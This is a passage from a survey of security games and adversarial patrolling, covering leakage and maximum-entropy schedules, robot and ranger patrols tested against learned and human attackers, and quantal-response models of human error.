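The defender therefore can no longer compute the best schedule from coverage probabilities alone, and needs to know how often both targets in each pair have a guard on the same day. Xu and colleagues proved that optimizing over these pairs is NP-hard even when any guard can stand at any target, because it includes the standard hard problem of finding the most tightly connected group of a given size in a network. The defender's problem becomes tractable if only a few known targets can leak, because the defender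 then needs only the pairs that include one of them.

### The curse of correlation

In *Mitigating the Curse of Correlation in Security Games by Entropy Maximization*, Xu, Dughmi and colleagues (2018) called the underlying problem the curse of correlation, because an attacker who sees a guard at one place learns something about guards elsewhere. Their example is a conservation area divided into four cells, which two rangers patrol in the morning, at noon and in the afternoon. The defender has a desired coverage probability for every cell at each time. Mixing three complete patrol plans in the right proportions achieves all of these probabilities.

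A poacher who checks the top-left cell in the morning can identify a cell that will certainly be unguarded in the afternoon. If a ranger is there, the rangers are following the third plan, which leaves two particular cells empty in the afternoon. If no ranger is there, they are following one of the other two plans, both of which leave the bottom-left cell empty in the afternoon. The poacher doesn't need to know the whole mixed strategy, only how the morning in one cell relates to the afternoon in the others, which a record of past patrols would show.

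Some correlation is unavoidable. If two guards are always at two different targets out of four, one guard is left for the other three targets when target 1 has a guard, and two are left when it doesn't. The 2018 paper proves more generally that if the defender always uses every guard, watching any target that is guarded only some of the time reduces the attacker's total uncertainty about the rest.

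But the unavoidable part can be very small. Suppose ten guards cover 100 targets and every set of ten is equally likely. Each target is open 90% of the time, and seeing a guard at one target raises the chance that each other target is open to only 90.9%. An attacker watching a single pair of targets would need about a century of daily records to detect a difference that small. Most of the damage in the rangers' example comes from how the defender mixed the plans.

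Standard algorithms tend to produce small mixtures because small ones are quick to compute. Comb sampling, for example, treats each guard as a column of height 1. It fills the columns one after another with blocks, one per target, each as tall as that target's coverage probability. A block that overflows continues at the bottom of the next column. The algorithm then draws a horizontal line at a random height and guards the targets the line crosses. This always gives the right coverage, but it uses at most one more assignment than there are targets. In the four-target example, it produces three equally likely pairs: targets 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 4. Whenever target 1 is guarded, target 4 is open, and the defender's payoff under the leak is again −4/3.

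Larger problems usually require column generation, a method that starts with a few assignments and adds others only while they improve the defender's payoff. On simulated air marshal problems with 100 flights, this produced a mixture of 53 assignments on average. In principle, an attacker could identify which of the 53 was in use from as few as six well-chosen sightings.

### The most random schedule with the same coverage

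The 2018 paper proposes keeping the coverage probabilities unchanged and choosing the maximum-entropy schedule, the most random mixture that produces them. Entropy measures the uncertainty of a draw in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit. In the four-target example, the schedule that draws between two fixed pairs has an entropy of 0.92 bits, and the maximum-entropy schedule has 2.34.

When any guard can stand at any target, a maximum-entropy schedule gives each target a weight, and the probability of an assignment is proportional to the product of the weights of the targets in it. In the example, the weights are about 2.73 for targets 1 and 2 and 1 for targets 3 and 4. The schedule therefore guards targets 1 and 2 together 38.5% of the time, targets 3 and 4 together 5.2% of the time, and each of the four mixed pairs 14.1% of the time. In their earlier paper, Xu and colleagues gave a fast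 way to draw from such a schedule without listing the assignments. The method goes through the targets one at a time and includes each with a probability that depends on how many guards are left.

The table gives the defender's average payoff in the four-target example when the attacker sees the status of one target. A leak at target 4 has the same effect as one at target 3.

| Schedule | No leak | Target 1 leaks | Target 2 leaks | Target 3 leaks |
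|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two fixed pairs | 0 | −1.33 | −1.33 | −1.33 |
| Six pairs, as above | 0 | −0.89 | −0.89 | −0.89 |
| Maximum entropy | 0 | −0.91 | −0.91 | −0.91 |
| Best against a leak at target 1 | −0.33 | −0.33 | −1.44 | −1.22 |

The maximum-entropy schedule's payoff doesn't depend on guessing which target leaks, though it is slightly below the best in every column with a leak. The schedule designed for a leak at target 1 does much better than the others if target 1 leaks, but worse than the two fixed pairs if target 2 leaks.

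Where rangers and air marshals are now limits where they can be next. The 2018 paper shows that, for patrols that move through space and time, drawing from the maximum-entropy schedule is #P-hard, even with only two time periods. This means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. The task involves counting because the probability of one patrol plan depends on a weighted count of all of them.

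Two practical cases are easier. With only one or two patrol teams, an algorithm can count one time period at a time, keeping a running total for each pair of positions the teams could occupy. The other case is air marshals who fly round trips. If two marshals' trips to the same city cross, so that the one who arrives first leaves last, they can swap return flights without changing which flights have a marshal. The algorithm therefore needs to count only the plans without crossings, which it can do quickly. For other cases, the 2018 paper offers a fast heuristic, CARD, which builds a new random mixture with the right coverage for every draw.

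### Simulated tests of maximum-entropy schedules

Xu and colleagues' 2015 experiments used payoffs from the Los Angeles airport checkpoints and random zero-sum games with 20 targets and 10 guards. The attacker saw the status of one target with a probability that they varied from 0 to 1. Even one leaking target sharply lowered the defender's payoff, and lowered it further when the attacker could choose which target to observe. The best schedule against the leak cut the loss by about half compared with comb sampling in the random games, and by about a third on the airport data. When any target could leak, the maximum-entropy schedule was almost as good as the best one and took seconds to compute instead of about three minutes. Comb sampling did equally well when the order of targets was reshuffled for each draw, so an agency could get most of the benefit from a small change to its existing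 software.

In the 2018 tests, Xu and colleagues examined what happens when the defender is wrong about the leak. They generated random zero-sum games with 20 targets and six guards, and compared the maximum-entropy schedule and CARD with the schedule that is optimal for a specified leak. The optimal schedule did best when the defender knew exactly which target leaked. It did worse than the others when the defender had only a rough idea, or when nothing leaked but the attacker had convinced the defender that one target did. The optimal schedule shifts guards towards the target the defender expects to leak, so such a bluff can draw them away from the target the attacker really wants.

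Another simulation had two patrollers moving among nine cells. The attacker saw some of the cells at the start and struck in the last time period. The maximum-entropy schedule beat column generation throughout, and its payoff came closer to the payoff without any leak as the patrols got longer. With nine time periods, it stayed close to that payoff even if the attacker saw six of the nine cells at the start, because a patroller's early position becomes less useful for predicting later ones. The test therefore favors the maximum-entropy schedule, since a poacher who sees a ranger and strikes in the next period has much better information.

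In the air marshal problems, column generation did worse as the share of flights with a marshal rose, because it then needed fewer assignments to reach the optimal coverage. The maximum-entropy schedule used 99,997 different assignments in 100,000 draws.

The attackers in all these tests knew the mixed strategy and responded perfectly to what they saw, so the results are a fair test against an attacker who has already learned every correlation. But all of the games were zero-sum. In a general-sum game, a leak can help the defender, who may want the attacker to know that a target is guarded.

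### Patrols that move while the attack is under way

So far, we have assumed that an attack is instantaneous. If an attack takes time, the defender can still catch the attacker by arriving before it ends, so the attacker wants to know when the patrol will be back. A patrol that visits every place as often as possible may then give no protection.

Agmon, Kaminka and Kraus (2011), in *Multi-Robot Adversarial Patrolling*, describe a 100-meter circular fence with four robots that each move one meter per second. The best regular patrol spaces the robots evenly and sends them in the same direction, so that one passes each point every 25 seconds. An intruder needs 20 seconds to get through the fence, so one who knows the routine can start just after a robot passes and will always succeed.

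Agmon and colleagues make the robots turn around at random. At each step a robot continues with probability p and turns with probability 1 − p, and turning takes one step. The intruder knows p and the position of every robot, and enters at the weakest point. The defender chooses p to maximize the chance of detection at that point. Under this kind of strategy, the robots do best if they stay evenly spaced and all turn at the same moment. Giving them all the same pseudorandom seed can achieve this, but then an intruder who extracts the seed from one robot can predict them all.

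The benefit of random turning depends on how long an intrusion takes compared with the gap between robots. If an intrusion takes at least as long as the gap, a regular patrol catches every intruder. If it takes less than about half as long, some point is always out of reach and no patrol can protect it. In between, random turning always gives some protection, while a regular patrol gives none against this intruder. With an intrusion time of eight steps, the highest achievable probability of detection at the weakest point is 0.423 if the robots are nine steps apart, and 0.05 if they are 15 steps apart.

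The best patrols use only limited randomness. With robots 16 steps apart, the best probability of continuing forward at each step was above 0.8 for every intrusion time that Agmon and colleagues tried. A robot that turns around too often keeps revisiting the same few segments and rarely reaches those halfway to the next robot.

The fence robots face an intruder who strikes once, at the worst possible point. An attacker can also watch a patrol and wait for a good moment, as at the two gates. *Infinite Horizon Adversarial Patrolling on Networks*, by Vorobeychik, An and Tambe, models this kind of attacker against a patrol that moves between targets along the links of a network. Its example is the Coast Guard, whose ships are easy to see. At each step the attacker sees where the patrol is, knows the probabilities of its next move, and can either attack at once or wait. The attacker loses something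 by waiting, because a success one step later is worth only a fraction δ of a success now.

The value to the attacker of seeing the patrol at a given place is the larger of the expected payoff from the best immediate attack and the discount factor δ times the average value of the places the patrol may go next. For the two gates, with δ = 0.95, a forced day is worth 1 to the attacker, and attacking at once on a coin-toss day is worth 1/2. The value of waiting on a coin-toss day is v = 0.95 × (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × v), or about 0.90. The attacker does better to wait whenever δ is above 2/3.

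Vorobeychik and colleagues computed good patrols on random networks with up to 1,000 targets. Networks with more links gave the defender better results, because a patrol with more possible next moves is harder to anticipate. They also let the defender build links at a cost of 0.005 each, on a scale where targets are worth up to 1. The defender was nearly as well protected as when links were free, so a few well-placed links can provide much of the benefit.

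The patrols in that model choose their next move from their current position alone, which can be a serious handicap when attacks take time. For example, a corridor might have a room at each end, with each move between the corridor and a room taking one minute and a burglary taking four. A patroller who remembers the last room visited can alternate between the two, returning to each every four minutes, and will interrupt every burglary. A patroller without memory has to pick a room at random each time. If the burglar sees this patroller leave the corridor for one room and starts on the other, the patroller will arrive in time only if the next random choice is the burglar's room. No choice of probabilities makes that chance greater than 1/2 for both rooms.

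Klaška, Kučera and colleagues (2021), in *Regstar*, proved that a patrol with limited memory can come arbitrarily close to the best protection any patrol can give. The attacker in their model knows the strategy and sees every move, including the direction the patroller takes on leaving a place. They developed an algorithm that finds such patrols and applied it to a network of 18 cash machines in Montreal. Memory made the most difference in models of office buildings with corridors, for the same reason as in the example. The patroller in the corridor catches every burglar despite being completely predictable, so unpredictability helps only when the patrol cannot get back in time.

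### Frequent visits and unpredictable visits

Randomizing a patrol route usually makes trips longer, so the defender makes fewer visits. Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues measured this tradeoff in *Coordinating Randomized Policies for Increasing Security of Agent Systems*, for patrols planned without any model of the attacker. In ten test problems, they looked for the most random plan that still achieved a given share of the best possible reward. Maximum randomness meant giving up about half of the reward, and keeping all of it required a fixed plan. These results don't show how much randomness a defender should use, because that depends on what the attacker stands to lose.

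*Patrol Security Game* (Yang, Weng and colleagues, 2024) includes that loss. In its model, the attacker chooses when and where to strike and how long to stay, gains something for each unit of time, and incurs a penalty if the patrol arrives. Suppose the attacker gains 1 per minute and begins just after a visit. The patrol could return exactly every ten minutes, or it could have a one-in-ten chance of returning in any given minute. Either way, it returns every ten minutes on average.

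| Penalty if caught | Attacker's best payoff, fixed ten-minute interval | Attacker's best payoff, random return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 9 | 5 |
| 10 | 9 | 0 |

With no penalty for being caught, the attacker stays until the patrol arrives, and only the average time to the next visit matters. Yang and colleagues show that the defender should then minimize expected waiting times, if each site yields a constant gain per unit of time. With a penalty, an attacker facing the regular patrol leaves after nine minutes and is never caught. Under the random patrol, every minute carries the same risk, and at a penalty of 10 an attack is no longer worthwhile.

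Real sites are some distance apart, so a patrol that makes its returns this irregular will spend more time traveling. Yang and colleagues tested several ways to balance irregularity against travel time. One follows a short tour of all the sites but skips each site with a fixed probability. More skipping makes the patrol less predictable but lengthens the gaps between visits. Another trains a neural network to produce short tours, with an extra reward for variety. For each schedule, they calculated the attacker's best time, place and duration when the attacker could see the patrol everywhere, only at the chosen site, or not at all.

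The tests used 30 random sites and, separately, crime data from 77 neighborhoods in Denver. When the attacker's gain per minute grew over time, the balanced methods did much better than a patrol designed only to keep waiting times short. If the attacker's payoff against a fixed tour is set to 1, then in one case with a penalty of 2.18 the payoff was about 4 against the short-wait patrol and about 0.25 against the neural network's patrol. When the gain per minute was constant, the short-wait patrol was competitive unless the attacker could see the patrol at every site. No method was best in every case, but more random methods tended to do best when penalties were high and the attacker could watch the patrol.

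Randomness alone did very badly over long distances. With no penalty and an attacker who could see everything, a patrol that followed a maximum-entropy random walk gave the attacker 1.2 times the payoff of the fixed tour at 50 sites, and more than 130 times at 100 sites or more. The maximum-entropy schedules for rangers and air marshals avoid this problem because they keep every coverage probability fixed and randomize only how the assignments combine. The defender loses nothing by using them if there is no leak, whereas a random walk that ignores distance makes fewer visits.

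## Simulations: attackers trained on patrol data

Most of the attackers discussed so far knew the patrol's probabilities from the start. In a few experiments, the attacker begins with no knowledge and has to learn where to strike from what it sees. The most direct of these involves teams of robots that guard a building. In *Time-Constrained Intelligent Adversaries for Automation Vulnerability Testing*, Ward, Bott and colleagues (2025) built a program that watches the robots for up to an hour and makes one attempt to enter part of the building unseen, for instance to plant a listening device.

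### A neural network that trains while it watches

The program represents the building as a map of places joined by routes. An attack succeeds if no robot visits the chosen place for a set time after the attack starts. Ward and colleagues used times of 30, 90 and 180 seconds. The attacker has 300, 1,200 or 3,600 seconds in total to watch and attack. It can start at any place without raising suspicion beforehand, as a corrupt employee might.

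At every time step, the attacker sees where all the robots are and computes three numbers for each place. The first is the time since a robot last visited. The second is how close the robots are, calculated by adding up 1 divided by each robot's distance, so robots 10 and 40 meters away give 0.1 + 0.025 = 0.125. The third is how fast they are approaching, calculated by adding up each robot's speed towards the place divided by its distance. A small neural network uses these numbers from the most recent time steps to predict, for each place, whether an attack started now would succeed.

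The attacker can label its own training data. If an attack takes 90 seconds, then 90 seconds after each observation the attacker knows whether a robot has visited each place since, and so whether an attack there would have worked. Each observation therefore gives one labeled example per place. At each time step, the program picks a few labeled examples at random and adjusts the network slightly. The network starts every run with random settings, so it uses nothing learned from other buildings or patrols.

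Because the attacker gets only one attempt, it also needs a rule for when to stop training. Ward and colleagues forbid any attack in the first half of the available time. After that, the attacker keeps training as long as the estimated chance that the network will predict at least one more opening in time to use it is above 99.9%. Once the chance drops below that, the attacker strikes at the next predicted opening. For example, if the network predicts an opening in 1% of time steps, and these are independent, the attacker stops training when about 690 usable steps remain.

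### What the attacker gained by learning

Ward and colleagues tested the attacker on four patrol methods in a robot simulator. Three try to keep the gaps between visits to each place short. In DTAP the robots divide up the places by auction, in ER each robot predicts how long places will have gone without a visit, and in CBLS the robots learn as they patrol. The fourth method, RAND, sends each robot to a random neighboring place that no other robot has announced it is heading for. They saved 50 hour-long recordings for each combination of method, map (three in total) and number of robots (1, 2, 4, 8 or 12), 3,000 in all. They replayed the recordings to the attackers, so the robots could not react to an attack.

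The trained attacker succeeded in 60% of runs with 300 seconds available, 71% with 1,200 seconds and 76% with 3,600. An attacker who picked a random place at a random time succeeded in about 53%, however long the run. Learning helped most against the strongest patrols. Against one robot, the trained attacker succeeded 91% of the time and the random one 82%, but against twelve robots they succeeded 44% and 25% of the time. More time would not have helped much, because Ward and colleagues had kept the network small so that it could learn from little data, and in early tests it barely improved after the first hour.

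The type of learner made a large difference. *An Empirical Method for Benchmarking Multi-Robot Patrol Strategies in Adversarial Environments* (Ward and Hunt, 2023) proposed testing patrols against simulated attackers, because designers usually judged patrols only by how regularly they visited each place. Its attacker estimated the chance of success in each state of the building and chose in advance the states in which it would strike. With six hours to learn, it clearly beat a random attacker. With an hour or less, on the same recordings as the new network, it succeeded 47% to 56% of the time, no real improvement on chance. A patrol that withstands one learning attacker may therefore still fail against another.

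The table gives success rates for each patrol method, averaged over maps, team sizes, time limits and attack lengths. The "departure" attacker follows a fixed rule of striking the first place it sees a robot leave. The "full-knowledge" attacker knows everything the robots will do, including RAND's future random choices, which no real attacker could know.

| Patrol method | Random attacker | Departure attacker | Trained attacker | Full-knowledge attacker |
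|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTAP (auction) | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| ER | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| CBLS | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| RAND | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.74 | 1.00 |

### Poor coverage or predictability

The random patrol did worst against the trained attacker and the auction-based one did best. Ward and colleagues attribute this to coverage. Robots that wander at random can leave large parts of a building with no robot nearby for a long time, and an attacker can exploit that without predicting any robot's next move. They conclude that designers should give some weight to efficient coverage, even if that makes patrols more predictable.

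The random attacker's results support this explanation. That attacker uses no information about the patrol, so its success rate depends only on how often robots visit. Its success rate was 0.18 higher against RAND than against DTAP, while the trained attacker's was only 0.10 higher. Learning raised the success rate by 0.22 against DTAP and by 0.14 against each of the other three patrols, so RAND's whole disadvantage was present before the attacker learned anything.

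These results do not show that the random patrol was harder to learn. The random attacker already succeeded 60% of the time against RAND, which left less room for improvement. Learning removed 38% of the random attacker's failures against DTAP and 35% against RAND. Against DTAP, the departure attacker's fixed rule achieved about two thirds of the trained attacker's gain. The rule works because DTAP's robots do not turn straight back to a place they have just left, whereas the other methods' robots often do.

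It is also unclear how much of the gain came from learning patterns. The attacker had a live view of every robot, and a place far from all of them is a good target whatever the patrol's habits are. Ward and colleagues did not include a fixed rule such as "attack the place farthest from any robot", which would have been a fairer baseline.

Earlier simulations also show that coverage matters but give unpredictability a larger role. Ward, McConville and Hunt (2024), in *Lightweight Decentralized Neural Network-Based Strategies for Multi-Robot Patrolling*, designed two neural-network patrols that beat existing methods both at keeping visits frequent and against a learning attacker. *Markov Chains with Maximum Return Time Entropy for Robotic Surveillance* (2018) describes an intruder who learns how long a patrol tends to stay away from a place and then picks the best moment to strike. On a map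 based on San Francisco crime data, a patrol with hard-to-predict return times caught this intruder more often than one designed to move around quickly, provided the attack was short. Both patrols moved randomly but, unlike RAND, had been optimized. This fits the theoretical tradeoff between frequent and unpredictable visits.

### Real robots, and what the scores leave out

Ward and colleagues also recorded three wheeled robots patrolling an office with the RAND method and replayed 25 recordings of 20 minutes each. Averaged over two time limits and three attack lengths, the trained attacker succeeded 75% of the time and the random attacker 66%. With only 25 recordings, the outcome of one run changes any one success rate by 4 percentage points. For 30-second attacks with the full 20 minutes available, the departure rule succeeded in all 25 recordings and the trained attacker in 23. For three-minute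 attacks with only five minutes available, the trained attacker had almost no data to learn from, and both it and the random attacker succeeded 36% of the time.

Ward and colleagues caution against strong conclusions from this part. Battery life ruled out hour-long runs, and no robot or human attacker entered the office. Since the robots used only the random method, the recordings also can't confirm that a patrol with better coverage resists a learning attacker in a real building.

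The main limitation for security games is that none of the four patrols was a computed equilibrium. Ward and colleagues point out that game-theoretic patrols almost always assume a single defender and need long calculations that any change to the building would invalidate. In RAND, each robot picks its next place by chance, but nobody chose the probabilities to protect the weakest place. RAND's poor results are therefore weak evidence about how an equilibrium schedule would perform.

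The attacker's live view is an extreme case of information leakage, so the simulation does not estimate how much a trained attacker would gain from past records alone.

The scoring also affects the results. All places are worth the same, so the defender can't gain by concentrating on the important ones. Running out of time without attacking counts the same as getting caught, so the attacker has no reason to be careful. An attacker who succeeds 74% of the time and gets caught otherwise would lose on average if the penalty for capture were more than about 2.8 times the reward for success. With a penalty that high, the attacker would wait for safer openings, and unpredictable patrols might compare better than they do here.

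### Inferring what the patrol is trying to do

Agmon and colleagues recount that a 2008 study of patrols already included a simulated attacker that used statistics to predict whether a robot would visit a place soon. An attacker can instead use inverse reinforcement learning to infer the patrol's aims and predict its movements from them. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with observed behavior and looks for a reward that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for behavior that earns a lot of it.

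In *Multi-Robot Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Occlusion with Interactions*, Bogert and Doshi (2014) had a robot look out through a room's open door at two other robots patrolling a hallway. The observing robot modeled each patroller's reward as a weighted sum of a few features, such as whether it kept moving and where it turned around. It searched for the weights that best fit its observations, used them to simulate both robots' future patrols, and planned a route to its goal that stayed out of their sight.

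After watching for about 350 seconds, the intruder succeeded as often as one that already knew both patrollers' behavior. But the intruder's success rate never exceeded about 60%, even though the patrols were simple loops. In tests with physical robots, where the intruder could see about 10% of the area, its success rate started low and also rose to about 60% as it watched longer.

The attacker needs little data because it has only a few weights to estimate, and it can fill in the parts of the route it never sees. Later work made the attacker more practical. The intruder in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations* (2017) both watches and listens for the patrolling robot. The intruder in *I2RL* (Arora, Doshi and Banerjee, 2021) updates the reward it has inferred as new observations arrive, and it did significantly better than one that learned from all the data at once.

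All of these attacks were on patrols with a definite routine. If each day's patrol were drawn independently from a mixed strategy, the method could at best recover the priorities behind the probabilities, not predict that day's patrol.

### More data cannot repair a wrong model

Bogert and Doshi found that when two patrollers met in a narrow hallway, one had to stop or step aside. A version of their attacker that ignored these encounters became less accurate as it saw more of the area, probably because it treated the stops and sidesteps as noise. With a full view, it learned no more than with a 10% view.

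John, Díaz-García and colleagues (2026), in *Deceptive Stochastic Patrolling via Markov Chain Lifting*, prove that this kind of error can persist forever. Their attacker assumes that the patrol's next move depends only on where it is now. For example, a patrol that walks back and forth along a row of four rooms leaves each middle room to the left half the time and to the right half the time. An attacker who counts moves from each room concludes that the patrol picks a direction at random in the middle rooms, and watching longer does not correct this.

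The mistake makes the attacker overestimate how much time it has. If the attacked room is picked with probability proportional to how often the patrol visits it, the coin-tossing patrol takes 4.2 steps on average to reach it, while the real patrol takes 2.6.

But the real patrol in this example is completely predictable to anyone who remembers the last two rooms. That attacker can strike an end room just as the patrol leaves and know that it will return on the sixth step. The network of Ward and colleagues would probably detect this pattern, since its input covers several recent time steps and the direction in which each robot is moving. John and colleagues also consider patrols that turn around at random but remember their direction, and they argue that even an attacker who suspects this would find the hidden memory hard to reconstruct. A defender who relies on that difficulty depends on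 the attacker's choice of model, which is riskier when the attacker can use a general-purpose learner.

### Trained attackers against computed patrols

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Green Security Games with Real-Time Information* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2018) simulates a game between a ranger and a poacher, the closest thing to a trained attacker facing an equilibrium patrol. Both players leave footprints on a grid, and each sees only the other's footprints in its current cell. The poacher sets snares. The ranger gains by removing them or catching the poacher and loses when a snare catches an animal, and the game is zero-sum. Each side's strategy can be a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to estimate the long-run payoff of every possible move.

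To compute a patrol, Wang and colleagues start with a few strategies for each side and find the equilibrium among them. They then train a new network for each side to exploit the other side's equilibrium mixture, add both networks to the collection and repeat. They compared the resulting patrol with random sweeping, a hand-written patrol in which the ranger walks to the edge of the park in a random direction, follows the boundary and tracks any footprints she crosses. They then trained a new poacher against each patrol, for longer than in any round of the computation. The trained poacher always did more damage than a hand-written one based on expert advice.

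On the largest grid, seven cells by seven, the ranger's average payoff against the trained poacher was −4.06 with random sweeping and −0.54 with the best computed patrol. Where animals were concentrated in certain areas, the figures were −4.25 and −2.35. Computing patrols against learning opponents helped a good deal, but this depended on starting from sensible strategies. Starting from random networks produced a patrol that scored −10.65 on the first kind of map, far worse than random sweeping.

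The computed patrols were still some way from equilibrium. Five days of computing allowed only about four rounds of training on the largest grid. On a three-by-three grid, where Wang and colleagues could calculate the poacher's exact best response, their best patrol scored 0.85 and a standard equilibrium algorithm with the same computing time scored 1.01. They could not calculate exact best responses on the larger grids, so a better-trained poacher might do more damage there than the scores reflect.

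*Energy as a Concealable State* (Mareddy, 2026) studies a drone that must return to base to recharge. The attacker can't see the battery's charge but can watch the drone's movements and might infer when it is about to leave. When Mareddy trained both sides at once, each adapting to the other, the share of attacks the drone stopped fell from about 25% in the first half of training to 9% in the second, partly because the battery was too small for any defense to work. With a larger battery and a training method that averages over each side's past strategies, the drone stopped about 87% of attacks in one run, though a second run was less stable.

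That 87% is hard to interpret because, at the same battery size, a hand-designed drone patrol stopped only 25% of attacks by a worst-case attacker. Either the learned patrol is far better or the attacker trained alongside it is weak. Freezing the patrol and training a new attacker against it would show which. Mareddy plans to run this test and to compare attackers with and without memory, but has not yet reported results.

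Researchers who can compute a patrol directly seldom train an attacker to test it. For example, *Memory Assignment for Finite-Memory Strategies in Adversarial Patrolling Games* (Kůr, Musil and Řehák, 2026) calculates the damage from an attacker who knows the patrol strategy, sees every move and waits for the best moment. No trained attacker can do more damage within the same model. But the calculation assumes that the patrol runs exactly as designed. An attacker trained on a log of actual draws could also learn patterns caused by the supervisor's edits or a flawed random number generator, and none of these experiments includes such a test.

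### Language models as attackers and defenders

*Consensus Within, Competition Between* (Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh, 2026) used language models to control drones that attacked and defended a small region in 40-second runs. Intruders got through in 15% to 32% of runs, depending on how the defenders coordinated. Each second, the intruders chose only whether to attack or evade, and the defenders had no schedule for them to learn.

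Rock, paper, scissors gives a cleaner test of the equilibrium guarantee, because the right mixed strategy is known and guarantees an average score of 0. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) introduced a way to prompt a language model to make properly random choices, and tested it in 100-game matches against programs built to exploit patterns. Although only the programs saw the full history of moves, the model's average score was close to 0, as the theory predicts.

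Language models do much worse without a randomization tool. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) found that models without one played nearly the same move every time, and an opponent needed relatively few observations to earn more than the equilibrium payoff. What an opponent learned from one copy might also work against others running the same model with similar instructions. With the tool, every model closely followed the probabilities it was given, but it did not necessarily choose the right ones when it had to choose the probabilities itself.

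## Laboratory experiments: human attackers and models of their errors

Since about 2010, researchers have paid people to play the attacker in small security games. Schedules designed to account for human mistakes usually did better against these participants than the standard schedule did. Part of that advantage comes from mistakes that an attacker with a computer would not make.

### Why designers stopped assuming a perfect attacker

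Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010), in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, gave two reasons why a human attacker may not behave as the standard model assumes. An attacker who has watched a few patrols has only a rough idea of the probabilities, and even one who knows them may not work out which target is best. Researchers call such systematic departures from the best response bounded rationality.

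An attacker's mistakes can hurt the defender in a general-sum game, so modeling them can offer protection. In a zero-sum game they can't hurt the defender, and modeling them can only help the defender take advantage of them. Pita and colleagues proved that, in a zero-sum game, planning for an attacker who might pick any nearly best target does not change the defender's best schedule.

The experiments tested these ideas with a game modeled on Los Angeles airport, in which eight doors represented the terminals and three pirates were the guards. Engineering students at the University of Southern California tried to steal treasure from an unguarded door. Each started with 8 dollars and won or lost 15 cents per point, with payoffs between −10 and 10 points. In all, 218 students played 2,960 games.

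Some students saw no information about the guards before choosing, others saw 5 or 20 draws and had to infer the probabilities, and a last group saw the exact coverage probability of every door.

The new schedule, COBRA, differed from the standard one in two ways. It was designed for the case where the attacker picks the door that is worst for the defender among all doors within 2.5 points of the attacker's best. It was also based on the assumption that people start out believing all 56 possible guard assignments are equally likely and only partly abandon this belief as they observe more, which psychologists call anchoring. In COBRA's model, the attacker's perceived probability for an assignment is α/56 + (1 − α) times the true probability, where α runs from 1 for an attacker who has seen nothing to 0 for one who believes the true probabilities.

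With the first of four payoff tables, when students saw the exact probabilities, the standard schedule earned the defender −2.19 and a version of COBRA earned −0.33. The standard calculation had predicted 0.39 for its schedule, assuming that attackers would choose a door that only one student in eight chose.

Ties explain much of this result, so it is weaker evidence of human irrationality than it looks. Pita and colleagues chose three of the payoff tables so that tiny departures from the favorable tie-breaking convention would hurt the defender. In those tables, the average payoff from such a departure was between −1.30 and −1.96. A computer that broke the ties at random would therefore have caused most of the same damage.

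The fourth table was zero-sum, and its results matched the theory. COBRA did significantly better than the standard schedule against students who had seen only five draws. When students had seen 20 draws or the exact probabilities, the researchers set α at or near 0, and COBRA produced the same schedule as the standard method. A version that still assumed strong anchoring did worse.

With the third table, the standard schedule beat every alternative among students who saw the exact probabilities. The researchers then tried another value of α on 40 new students, and COBRA did slightly better, scoring −1.35 against −1.50. In the three general-sum tables, intermediate values of α worked best even though the students knew the probabilities. The researchers suggest that people find complicated mixed strategies hard to reason about.

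### Quantal response

COBRA protects against choices within 2.5 points of the best one and ignores all others. Pita, John and colleagues, in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, published in 2012, point out that an attacker who strays just past the cutoff can do the defender unlimited harm. Quantal response avoids the cutoff by giving every target some chance of attack. The probability that the attacker chooses target t is

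q(t) = exp(λ U(t)) / Σ exp(λ U(s)),

where U(t) is the attacker's expected payoff from target t and the sum runs over all targets s. The parameter λ measures how precisely the attacker chooses. At λ = 0 every target is equally likely, and as λ grows the choice approaches the best response.

In *Improving Resource Allocation Strategy against Human Adversaries in Security Games* (2011), Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues computed schedules for attackers who follow the quantal response model and for attackers who follow prospect theory, in which people misjudge probabilities and feel losses more strongly than gains. They compared the schedules in another game with eight targets and three guards, where participants saw the coverage probabilities. The schedule based on quantal response did significantly better than the previous leading ones, and the Coast Guard later used the model for its port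 patrols.

The fitted value of λ was 0.76. At that value, a participant was about twice as likely to attack one target as another worth one point less, and about ten times as likely if the difference was three points. An attacker who made no errors would always choose the target worth more.

### What a schedule tuned to human error gives up

Suppose one guard protects two targets in a zero-sum game. The large target is worth 10 to the attacker if unguarded and the small one 5, and both are worth 0 if guarded. If the guard covers the large target with probability c and the small one with probability 1 − c, the attacker expects 10(1 − c) from the large target and 5c from the small one. Both equal 3.33 at c = 2/3. With this equilibrium schedule, the defender therefore loses 3.33 on average to any attacker who can't predict which target will be guarded that day.

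Now suppose the defender believes that the attacker follows quantal response with λ = 0.1, which means very imprecise choices. The best schedule against this attacker covers the large target with probability about 0.89. The large target is then worth 1.10 to the attacker and the small one 4.45. A quantal attacker still attacks the large target 41.7% of the time, because the 3.35-point difference multiplies the odds of attacking the small target by only exp(0.335), or about 1.4. The defender's average loss is 0.417 × 1.10 + 0.583 × 4.45, or 3.05.

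An attacker who calculates exactly always hits the small target and takes 4.45.

| Coverage of large / small target | Loss to quantal attacker (λ = 0.1) | Loss to exact attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 / 0.33 (equilibrium) | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| 0.78 / 0.22 | 3.12 | 3.90 |
| 0.89 / 0.11 (tuned) | 3.05 | 4.45 |

The defender gains 0.28 if the model is right and loses about four times as much if the attacker is exact. The ratio of loss to gain is the same for every λ above about 0.07. At λ = 0.76, for example, the tuned schedule covers the targets with probabilities of about 0.70 and 0.30, and it loses 3.30 to the quantal attacker and 3.48 to the exact one. Both the gain and the loss are smaller here because a more precise attacker makes fewer errors to exploit, but the tuned schedule is still worse than the equilibrium if more than about a fifth of attackers are exact.

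A schedule fitted to human error therefore loses the guarantee that makes an equilibrium schedule safe against a learning attacker. The defender can limit the added risk by moving only partway from the equilibrium schedule to the fitted one. The schedule in the middle row of the table achieves three quarters of the gain with half the added risk.

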